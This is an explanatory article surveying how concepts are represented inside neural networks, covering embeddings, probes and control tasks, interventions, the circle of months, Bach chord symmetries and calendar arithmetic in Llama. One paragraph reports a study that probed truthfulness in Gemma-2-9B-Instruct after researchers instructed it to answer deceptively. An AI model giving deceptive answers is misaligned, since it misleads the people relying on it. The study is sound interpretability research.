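# Where Semantic Concepts Are Represented in Neural Networks: Embeddings, Population Activity and Graph Networks

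## Three places to look for a concept, and how to test each

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It turns its input into numbers, passes them through a series of layers and returns an output, such as the probability of every possible next word. Its designers choose the layers and the training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that the layers multiply their inputs by. Trained networks can complete sentences about months, recognise bridges in photographs and name capitals, even though nobody wrote in an entry for "March", "bridge" or "capital of". For four decades, researchers have asked what inside a network corresponds to such concepts.

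*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. A concept is different from a word, because a word such as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, while the concept "financial institution" should stay much the same wherever it appears. Researchers have looked for concepts in three main places: the vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that a network stores for words, the patterns of activity across many of its units, and the vectors that a graph neural network keeps for the nodes of a graph.

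### One word through a small network

Suppose a toy language model stores three invented numbers for each word. Given the phrase "the river bank", it first looks up "bank" in a table and retrieves (1, 1, 0). This vector is a static embedding. Training set its values, and the model retrieves the same vector for "the loan from the bank", so the vector does not yet distinguish the two meanings.

The vector then passes through the model's layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from other words, and here it adds (0, 1, 0) based on "river". The second, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each word position alone and adds (0, 0, 1). The total is (1, 2, 1). In the sentence about the loan, attention adds (1, 0, 0) instead, and the total is (2, 1, 1). These totals are called contextual embeddings because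 the same word gets different vectors in different contexts. Each of the three coordinates is the output of one unit, also called a neuron. The whole list is an activation vector, or hidden state. Real models have hundreds or thousands of units per position and often dozens of layers.

The vector after any layer equals the input embedding plus everything the attention and MLP steps have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling between steps. Engineers call this running total the residual stream.

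Neuroscientists would call an activation vector population activity, the joint state of many neurons. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, contrasts two old views of it: the local view, that each neuron stands for one interpretable variable, and the distributed view, that every neuron helps encode many concepts, so researchers have to study the whole layer as a single space. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces one of the methods used on artificial networks to the analysis of brain scans, where each measured point averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can read every unit exactly.

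A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. It gives each node a vector, the node state, which at first holds only facts about that node, such as an atom's element. At every layer, the network updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, a step called message passing. After two layers, the state of a carbon atom depends on atoms up to two bonds away, so it can reflect the group or ring around the atom.

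The three places overlap, so they are not rival theories of where concepts are represented. A contextual embedding is a pattern of population activity at one word position, and a node state is such a pattern at one node. A static embedding differs because it is stored in the network's weights. The philosopher Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, likewise separates content stored in weights from content in the vectors that pass through the network. The places differ in what the vector belongs to and in how relations between things get into it.

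| Vector | Belongs to | How relations enter |
|---|---|---|
| Static embedding | a vocabulary entry | by lookup: training has already fixed how "king" differs from "queen" |
| Contextual embedding | a word position in one text, at one layer | by computation: attention weighs which words bear on which |
| Node state | a node in one graph, at one layer | by given edges, which arrive with the input |

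The middle row depends a good deal on the architecture. Mallory argues that attention is powerful because it compares vectors with one another, which makes the relations between them available for further computation. Older recurrent networks compress a text into one running state and have no such operation.

### Three meanings of "linear"

In the toy model, the second unit minus the first is 1 for the river bank, −1 for the lender and 0 for the static embedding. The weights in this subtraction, (−1, 1, 0), define a direction in the space of activation vectors. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent many concepts as directions like this one. In the strong version that Barez and colleagues describe, an activation vector is approximately a sum of such directions, one per concept, each multiplied by the concept's strength on that input. The weak version applies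 only to some concepts.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 16 papers using the term by the end of 2023 and 612 two years later. They criticize both versions of the hypothesis. The strong version, that all concepts are represented linearly, has counterexamples such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are represented linearly, is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not one of the "some".

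"Linear" can also refer to at least three different findings, which Victor Veitch sets out in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*. The first is parallel differences, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" points in the same direction as "man" minus "woman". The second is linear readout, where a weighted sum of units predicts, for example, whether the output will be English or French. The third is steering, where adding a fixed vector to the network's internal state changes one attribute of the output and leaves the rest unchanged. We can't assume in advance that a concept that is linear in one of these senses is linear in the others.

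The toy model hides the problem because the same vector, (−1, 1, 0), works for both reading the meaning and changing it. Adding it to the lender's vector (2, 1, 1) gives (1, 2, 1), the river bank. But suppose the first unit's values all double and every later step halves its weight for that unit. The network computes the same thing as before, but the steering vector must now be (−2, 1, 0) and the readout weights must be (−½, 1, 0). In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point that a steering vector and a probe's weights are different mathematical objects, even though they look alike in computer memory, and that equating them takes an extra assumption about the geometry of the space.

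Park, Choe and Veitch proposed such an assumption in 2024. As Bau explains it, they correct the usual measure of angle for how the model's output word vectors vary together. They chose the correction so that concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language, lie at right angles. The three meanings coincide under that measure. But the proof covers only the last layer, and Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, so in practice each meaning needs its own evidence.

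In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that linear methods work on transformers, despite their many nonlinear steps, because the parts of a transformer pass information to one another largely through linear maps. Whatever a later part reads in this way must therefore sit in a fixed subspace. They tested the idea by replacing the usual linear output step of a small transformer with a nonlinear one and training it on division in modular arithmetic. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear readout from the same hidden states reached about 20%. In other training runs, the number vectors settled into a circle and the linear readout succeeded. Linear structure is common in transformers, but a network can work without it.

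### Looking without changing anything

The simplest test measures how selective a single unit is. A unit for "blue" should respond strongly to the word "blue" and stay near zero otherwise. Many units fail because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. This is the main reason researchers moved on to directions.

Probing looks for a direction with the help of labels. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from activation vectors while the network itself stays fixed. The linear version is

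ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the activation vector, W holds the learned weights (one row per label), b holds learned offsets, and g turns the resulting scores into probabilities, or leaves them as they are if the target is a quantity. In the toy model W would be the single row (−1, 1, 0) and b would be zero. Researchers fit W and b on labelled examples and report the score on examples they held back.

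A high score can come from the probe itself. A part-of-speech probe, for example, can memorise that "walk" is a verb without using any grammatical information in the vector (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised the standard check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They randomly assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, kept that tag for every occurrence of the word, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising. On ELMo, an early network for contextual embeddings, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%.

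The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity, which is distinct from the selectivity of a unit. Here it is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have achieved most of its score by memorizing. Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but the second layer's probe was more selective (31.4 points to 26.0).

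Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to new confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states will succeed when transplanted into another run. The states come from the intermediate steps a model writes before answering. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

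Even a selective probe may succeed on a network that hasn't learned the concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough network with random, untrained weights. In their simulation, about 100 units were enough. They then tested DINOv3, a trained vision model, on drawings of people and animals. A linear probe explained 88% of the variation in the figures' positions. On the untrained version of the model, a probe still explained 33%, or 66% when better tuned.

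So they also ran the prediction backwards, from positions to activation vectors. Positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's vectors and 2% in the untrained model's. Training clearly increased this share, but position is still a minor part of what DINOv3's vectors hold. A concept stored faithfully along a curve, or on a direction with little variance, also gets a low backward score, so a low score does not refute a representation.

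Failed probes need the same care. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) observes that control tasks test whether a positive result is trustworthy, but that a separate analysis is needed to determine when a negative result is meaningful. In the modular-division model, for example, a linear probe missed information that the model was using with 95% accuracy.

Probes also need labels, so they find only what somebody thought to name, a limitation that Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Xeno-Interpretability*. Unsupervised decomposition finds directions without labels, and people then inspect the results and decide what, if anything, to call them. Principal component analysis, for instance, finds the directions along which activation vectors vary most, while sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at once.

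Researchers can also repeat a measurement over time, either while a network processes an input or across its training. Repeated measurements during training can show changes that a single probe score from the finished network does not. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 linguistic properties through 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia language models. Probe scores mostly rose and then levelled off. The pressure that training put on the directions the probes measured often peaked and then fell. Its first peak came before the steepest rise in the probe score for 11 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger.

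### Decodable and used

The tests so far show at most that information is present. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the formation of a representation and its use. A representation has formed if the concept can be read from the vector, and it is used if the rest of the network draws on it to produce the output. A layer may contain information that nothing downstream uses.

To test for use, researchers intervene: they change an internal state during a run and see whether the output changes as predicted. They can add a direction, as in steering, or swap in the state from a different input, which they call activation patching. Or they can remove a direction w from the activation vector h by projection:

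h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Applied to the toy model with w = (−1, 1, 0), this turns both "bank" vectors into (1.5, 1.5, 1), so later layers cannot use them to distinguish a riverbank from a lender. If the model then made mistakes in sentences about banks, that would be evidence that it uses the removed information. If it did not, the test would be inconclusive, because another copy of the information might survive elsewhere.

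In practice, probes can often decode information that the network doesn't use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes could read many task variables from a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but removing the probes' directions did about as much damage as removing random ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares directions in three models for the tendency to give up an answer. Removing the directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, even though the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 cut reversed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but these results show that a better-than-chance score is weak evidence that a model uses a direction.

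Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation vectors into thousands of features, then ranked the features twice, by weight in the probe and by influence on the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. When they ranked features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the order held but the margin shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%.

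Even a successful intervention does not settle whether a researcher has found a concept. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that probes and steering vectors respond to the statistics of the model's possible answers, and seem to detect or control a concept only where those statistics match the researcher's labels. An intervention that works across differently worded tasks is harder to explain this way than one tested on a single set of questions.

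Anyone who claims that a network represents a concept has to answer four questions. What carries the concept: a stored embedding, a single unit, a direction, a curve or a node state? How did researchers find it, and could their method have produced the same result from a random network or random labels? Does changing the carrier affect the network's behaviour as expected for that concept, and by more than an equally large random change would? How stable is the finding across datasets, layers, training runs and models? The last question is easy to neglect. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of static embeddings, solved 75% of analogy problems on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

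## The months of the year in word embeddings

The origin of a concept is easiest to see in static embeddings, because they are built from little more than counts of which words appear near each other. Mikolov and colleagues published the best-known method, word2vec, in 2013. It learns one vector per word from a large body of text. Training raises the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) when the words appear close together, and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. These adjustments alone place the twelve months roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and put "king" minus "man" plus "woman" near "queen".

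### From counts to coordinates

Let Pᵢ be the probability of meeting word i in the text, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of meeting words i and j within a few words of each other. If words fell at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ, so the interesting quantity is the departure from that product. The traditional measure of it is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMIᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Recent theory uses a close relative, the normalised co-occurrence matrix M*:

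M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Suppose that "ski" and "December" co-occur twice as often as they would by chance. Their PMI is log 2, about 0.69, and their entry in M* is 2/3, about 0.67. The two measures differ sharply only for pairs that co-occur far more or far less often than they would by chance. If two words never co-occur, their PMI is minus infinity, while their entry in M* is −2.

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec, given enough dimensions, would make the dot product of any two word vectors equal the words' pointwise mutual information (PMI), apart from some reweighting. Real embeddings represent ten thousand words or more with a few hundred coordinates each, so they can only approximate the PMI matrix. For a decade it was unclear which approximation word2vec learns.

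Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the answer for a near copy of word2vec. They replaced its training objective with a simpler one that agrees with it while the vectors are short, fixed how much weight each word pair gets, and proved that the best possible vectors come from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, here one per word, that the matrix returns unchanged except for an overall factor, the eigenvalue. Coordinate k of word i is then

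wᵢₖ = √λₖ · vₖ(i)

where vₖ is the eigenvector with the k-th largest eigenvalue, λₖ. The formula holds up to a rotation of the whole space, which changes no distance or angle. An embedding with 200 dimensions keeps the 200 strongest patterns and drops the rest, and training from small starting values picks them up one at a time, strongest first.

The proof covers a close approximation of word2vec, so the evidence for word2vec itself is experimental. Trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, word2vec scored 68.0% on a standard set of analogy questions. Vectors computed directly from M* scored 66.3%. Vectors computed the same way from PMI scored only 8.4%, because the very large negative entries for pairs of words that rarely occur together dominate the fit.

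The strongest patterns reflect broad topics. The words closest to the top three were personal names, words about government and words about geography. By the hundredth pattern, the closest words included "northern", "worker" and "laid", which have no obvious theme. So the patterns that organise an embedding need not match named concepts. An attribute such as sex or tense usually involves a few of these patterns.

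### Attributes and parallelograms

In the analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen, the differences king − man and queen − woman are approximately parallel and equal in length, so the four words form an approximate parallelogram. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) derives exact conditions for this. The four points must lie in one plane, and opposite sides must have equal length, which translates into a condition on the co-occurrence matrix. The paper doesn't explain why ordinary text should meet that condition.

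*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for these analogies. It treats a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or common and male or female, and assumes that each attribute independently affects which other words appear near the word. The attributes' effects on co-occurrence then multiply, so their effects on PMI, which is a logarithm, add up.

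A toy example with four words shows how the geometry arises. A pair of words gains 1 point of PMI if they agree on royalty and loses 1 if they disagree. Sex works the same way, but with 0.25 points. The example uses invented values and leaves out a constant that is the same for every pair.

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| queen | 0.75 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
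| man | −0.75 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| woman | −1.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Multiplying this matrix by the royalty pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) gives the same pattern times 4, and multiplying it by the sex pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) gives that pattern times 1. The attributes are therefore the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 4 and 1. Scaling each pattern to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the vectors king (1, 0.5), queen (1, −0.5), man (−1, 0.5) and woman (−1, −0.5). King minus man plus woman is (1, −0.5), which is exactly queen.

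In Wikipedia data, Korchinski and colleagues found that taking the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios consistently gave better analogies than using the raw ratios. In the raw ratios the effects of royalty and sex multiply, which creates an additional pattern, royalty times sex, with the value 1 for king and woman and −1 for queen and man. On that coordinate king minus man plus woman gives 3, while queen has −1, so the four words no longer form a parallelogram. When the attributes have weak effects, the extra pattern is weaker still, so a low-dimensional embedding leaves it out and the analogy still holds. The finding doesn't contradict the low 8.4% for PMI, because Korchinski and colleagues added a small constant before taking the logarithm, which keeps the values for words that never occur together from going to minus infinity.

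Real vocabularies lack most combinations of attributes, and real counts are noisy, but the result tolerates both. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the possible words, which removed more than 97% of the matrix, and added noise. Analogies still worked very well once the embedding had at least 12 dimensions. The researchers also removed from the Wikipedia matrix the direct co-occurrences of the pairs that an analogy tests, such as king with queen and man with woman, and accuracy barely fell. The relation between "king" and "queen" evidently doesn't depend on the two words appearing together, since it also shows up in how each co-occurs with thousands of other words.

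Analogies sometimes fail, however, and accuracy varies across the 13 families in the usual test of 19,544 questions, which range from plurals to nationalities. To see why, Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs from one family at a time and compared their difference vectors, such as "went" minus "going". These vectors would be identical if the analogies formed perfect parallelograms. Instead, each looked like a shared vector plus random noise, and families with a stronger shared part tended to score higher. Adding dimensions to the embeddings captured more of the shared part at first, but later added mostly noise.

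The score can fail to show this decline. Words move further apart as dimensions increase, so "Tokyo" may remain the nearest word to Japan + Paris − France even while the distance to it grows. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of a parallelogram than it seems. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning* (2023) cites a harsher criticism from Rogers and colleagues (2017), who argued that scores depend on how closely related all the words in a question already are, so the test may not measure analogical reasoning at all. The attribute model also does not account for words with several meanings, such as "bank", or for attributes arranged in a hierarchy, such as breeds that apply only to dogs.

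### Why the months form a circle

March differs from June in its place in the year rather than in yes-or-no attributes. This place is a matter of degree, and the order wraps around from December to January. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the shape of the month embeddings from the assumption that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and March should then appear together about as often, relative to chance, as June and August.

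The assumption is roughly true of English. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested it on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They replaced each month pair's entry in M* with the average for all pairs the same interval apart, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original entries.

Number the months m = 0 to 11 and write C(a) for the entry of two months a apart. Each row of the 12-by-12 matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, which makes it a circulant matrix. To find its eigenvectors, try a wave that completes n cycles per year, cos(2πnm/12). Multiplying it by the matrix gives

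Σₐ C(a) cos(2πn(m + a)/12) = [Σₐ C(a) cos(2πna/12)] · cos(2πnm/12)

The step uses the rule for the cosine of a sum. The sine terms cancel because the interval from March to May equals the interval from May to March. The bracket doesn't depend on m, so the wave comes back multiplied by a single number, its eigenvalue λₙ. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Together they give month m the coordinates

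√(λₙ/6) · (cos(2πnm/12), sin(2πnm/12))

For n = 1, these points lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart in calendar order. For n = 2, they go around the circle twice a year in steps of 60 degrees, so January and July coincide. Plotting one coordinate of the n = 2 circle as height above the n = 1 circle produces a saddle. Researchers have found this shape in language models and compared it to a Pringle.

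An embedding shows a clear circle only if the yearly loop is larger than the others. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off approximately exponentially with the interval. Karkada and colleagues set the length of the year to 2 units, so that six months is 1 unit, and let σ be the distance over which the association falls by a factor of about 2.7. With many evenly spaced points, the squared amplitude of the loop with n cycles is

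2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

When σ = 1, the yearly loop has a squared amplitude of 2/(1 + π²), or 0.184, and the half-yearly loop has 2/(1 + 4π²), or 0.049. The yearly loop therefore has about 3.7 times as much variance as the half-yearly loop (about 3.5 times using the exact formula for twelve points). It accounts for about 59% of the variance of all the loops combined, which is why a two-dimensional plot of the months looks like a circle and a three-dimensional plot looks bent. In this formula the ratio never exceeds 4, however slowly the association decays, so some bending always remains.

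### Wikipedia, Gemma and the trouble with May

To test the prediction, Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and compared the months with the theoretical curve. The relative sizes of the loops and their frequencies matched well. The overall scale usually did not, which they attribute to the theory's assumption that M* has no negative eigenvalues. The real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Storan and colleagues repeated the test on their smaller sample and measured each month's agreement with the theory using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way. The average was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels. The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on the yearly loop and 66 degrees on the half-yearly one.

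Engels and colleagues had already found circles for both months and weekdays inside large language models. Karkada and colleagues read the residual stream of the transformer Gemma 2 2B at the last word of prompts such as "The month of the year is April". The months again lay close to the predicted curve. Their proof doesn't extend to transformers, which learn from much more than pairs of words. The close fit suggests that simple co-occurrence statistics still shape what a transformer learns, but it doesn't establish how.

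"May" is also a verb, and as with "bank", both uses share one static vector, so the verb pulls the month away from its place on the circle. Karkada and colleagues left May out when they computed the axes for their Wikipedia plots, and Storan and colleagues separated the two senses before counting. Gemma shows the same distortion when the prompt is the bare word "May", and it persists through all the layers. In the sentence about the month of the year, the distortion fades as the vector passes through the network, a correction that is impossible with a static vector. A suitable prompt can change contextual embeddings even more, moving the days of the week out of their usual order altogether.

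The same theory covers sequences with a beginning and an end, such as years. Vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 trace an open, rippled curve in both the Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma. The Wikipedia curve has kinks around the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the same few years that co-occurrence no longer depends only on the interval between years. A linear probe can still read the year from this curve, since a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the approximation.

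### A circle without any month pairs

If months get their positions from how often they appear together, erasing that information should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the co-occurrence matrix. They set the co-occurrence probability for every pair of months to exactly what chance predicts, which changed 144 of the 625 million entries, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. They describe the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited only the matrix.

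The circle reappeared, with the months in the right order (the axes were again computed without May). The dot products between the month vectors were even close to the associations that the experiment had erased.

Their explanation is that the months are only a small part of a larger pattern. "Ski" keeps company with December, and "beach" and "hurricane" with August. Suppose that every such word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and that its probability rises and falls with the season t:

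P(i | t) = Pᵢ · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g peaks at zero. If the season is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year makes their co-occurrence depend only on the difference between tᵢ and tⱼ. The symmetry that the derivation assumed for the months now follows from a shared hidden cause, or latent variable, and it extends to every seasonal word. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of such words, while the damage from blanking out twelve months stays the same size. With enough seasonal words, the strongest eigenvectors hardly change. An embedding that keeps only the strongest patterns then fills in the blanks, much as it did for "king" and "queen".

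A smaller experiment supports this account. Karkada and colleagues built a matrix from just the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs blanked out, and the vectors still put the months in order. When number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the order disappeared. The seasonal words were selected because their vectors align strongly with those of the months, which makes the result a little less striking. A few words can therefore carry enough information to recover the order of the months, but the experiment doesn't measure how evenly that information is spread over the vocabulary. The reconstruction also improved with randomly chosen words, though more slowly.

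In the same paper, they combined seasons with yes-or-no attributes in one model. The two patterns were at right angles to each other, so a single embedding can contain both the circle of months and the parallelograms formed by royalty and sex without either distorting the other.

### Chords, stars and other symmetries

Shifting every month by the same amount leaves the statistics roughly unchanged. A set of such changes is a symmetry group if combining any two of them, or reversing one, gives another change in the set. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts to a much wider range of groups. Each group allows only certain basic patterns, and the text determines how strong each one is.

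Storan and colleagues' main example is the 24 major and minor triads, the three-note chords central to Western harmony, with one of each kind on each of the twelve notes. Transposition moves a chord up or down by some number of semitones. Inversion mirrors its notes and turns major chords into minor ones. They counted which chords appear near which in 371 chorales by Bach and found that treating all transpositions and inversions as equivalent preserved 82.2% of the variation in M*. Using transposition alone preserved 83.0% but required 26 free parameters instead of 19. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords preserved close to 82.2%.

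The theory then predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, and the Bach embeddings matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The leading circle is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to arrange keys, rather than a circle in semitone order. It places C next to G and G next to D. In the calendar formula, the strongest wave has n = 1 for months and n = 5 for chords. Each semitone therefore turns the chord by 150 degrees, and the seven semitones of a fifth turn it by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours. Months and chords both come in twelves, and the symmetry of a twelve-step cycle allows either arrangement, so the counts determine which one dominates.

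Once the chord counts have the symmetry, the shape follows by algebra, so the discovery is how nearly Bach's counts have it. The activations of ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, show the same circles, with a similarity of 0.91. But this prediction used the model's own activations instead of text statistics, and the comparison used a layer chosen because the pattern was strong there. The result shows that the transformer's geometry has the right form, but doesn't derive that geometry from the training data.

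Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, and found finer patterns on top of the sphere, equivalent to the faster waves in the calendar. To look for a source in text, they searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence significantly tracked distance in the sky. Embeddings from those four matched the true positions with a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. In the general Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence was almost unrelated to position. Language models may well learn the sphere from books organised as tours of the sky, but this result doesn't establish that, because the four books were selected for having the pattern. Nobody has identified any such symmetry for most words.

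### August plus six

The language model Llama-3.1-8B represents months and weekdays on circles, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving halfway round the circle of months.

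They used interventions to find where the model does the addition. For each quantity, such as the starting month, they searched for a small subspace of the residual stream whose contents they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect. For example, replacing the month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October" should make the model answer December. At the last word of the prompt, such swaps succeeded more than 95% of the time just before the MLP step of layer 18. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points and swaps of the answer began to work, so the addition happens in that step. Yet they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer with probes at that position until layers 22 to 25.

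Failing to find a circle is weak evidence by itself, but transplanting states between the two kinds of question gives stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. In the other direction, copying the state from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. More than 60% of the transplants in this direction gave the expected sum, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and none gave the name of a month. States from questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both sums mean March and would share a position on a circle of twelve months.

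The model does use circles for the addition itself, but it represents the sum as waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. Only 28 units in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, perform most of the computation for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

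Someone who had seen only the circle of months would have predicted the wrong algorithm. But Feucht and colleagues did not show that the circle is unused. They studied one model, Llama, and one type of question, counting forward. They also did not trace how Llama turns 14 into February, and the circle reappears after that step. Other models do compute with similar curves, for example to decide where to break a line of text.

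## Whether single units carry concepts: the rotation test

Twenty-eight units perform most of Llama's calendar arithmetic, but the months lie on a circle that need not line up with any unit. Neuroscientists were the first to argue over whether a single unit can stand for anything. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT about an imaginary surgeon who cured a man's obsession with his mother by removing several thousand "mother cells" from his brain. The story gave neuroscience the term "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one person and nobody else. The idea was mostly a joke until 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobes of epilepsy patients and found neurons that fired for one particular person. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry and to her name. The researchers did not call it a grandmother cell, because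 other cells may also respond to Berry, and this one might respond to people whose pictures the patient never saw. They took it as evidence for sparse coding, in which only a few neurons respond to any one thing.

On the opposing view, ensemble coding, a person is represented by a pattern of activity across many cells. Chang and Tsao's work on face cells supports this view. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, they found that about 50 shared axes describe a face, and that each cell responds in proportion to the face's position along an axis. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports similar coding in people, in 41% of the visually responsive recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right. One channel followed an axis from natural to artificial objects.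 Many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques show mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to several aspects of a task at once. The debate is still open, and Cao et al. (2025) place the ensemble view of faces at one of its two extremes.

### Airplanes, ski resorts and a cat-car unit

Artificial networks have units that look like concept cells. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, an image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The training labels named only scenes, such as "hangar" and "ski resort", not objects. For each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where the unit's activity was in its top 1%. They then measured how much these regions overlapped with regions that a separate model had labelled as a particular concept, such as airplane.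 Unit 150 matched airplanes. On a different collection of images, a simple threshold on this unit's activity distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The layer's units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, but the standard for a match was low. Unit 150 had an overlap score of only 9.0%, which is the area that the two regions share divided by the total area that they cover together.

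Better evidence comes from switching units off. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and without the top 20 units it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. A loss confined to one class in 365 barely changes overall accuracy, which helps to explain an earlier result that seemed to count against concept units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) recounts that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others.

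Language models have such units too. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found one that tracked sentiment, and in 2019 Lakretz and colleagues found units for grammatical number.

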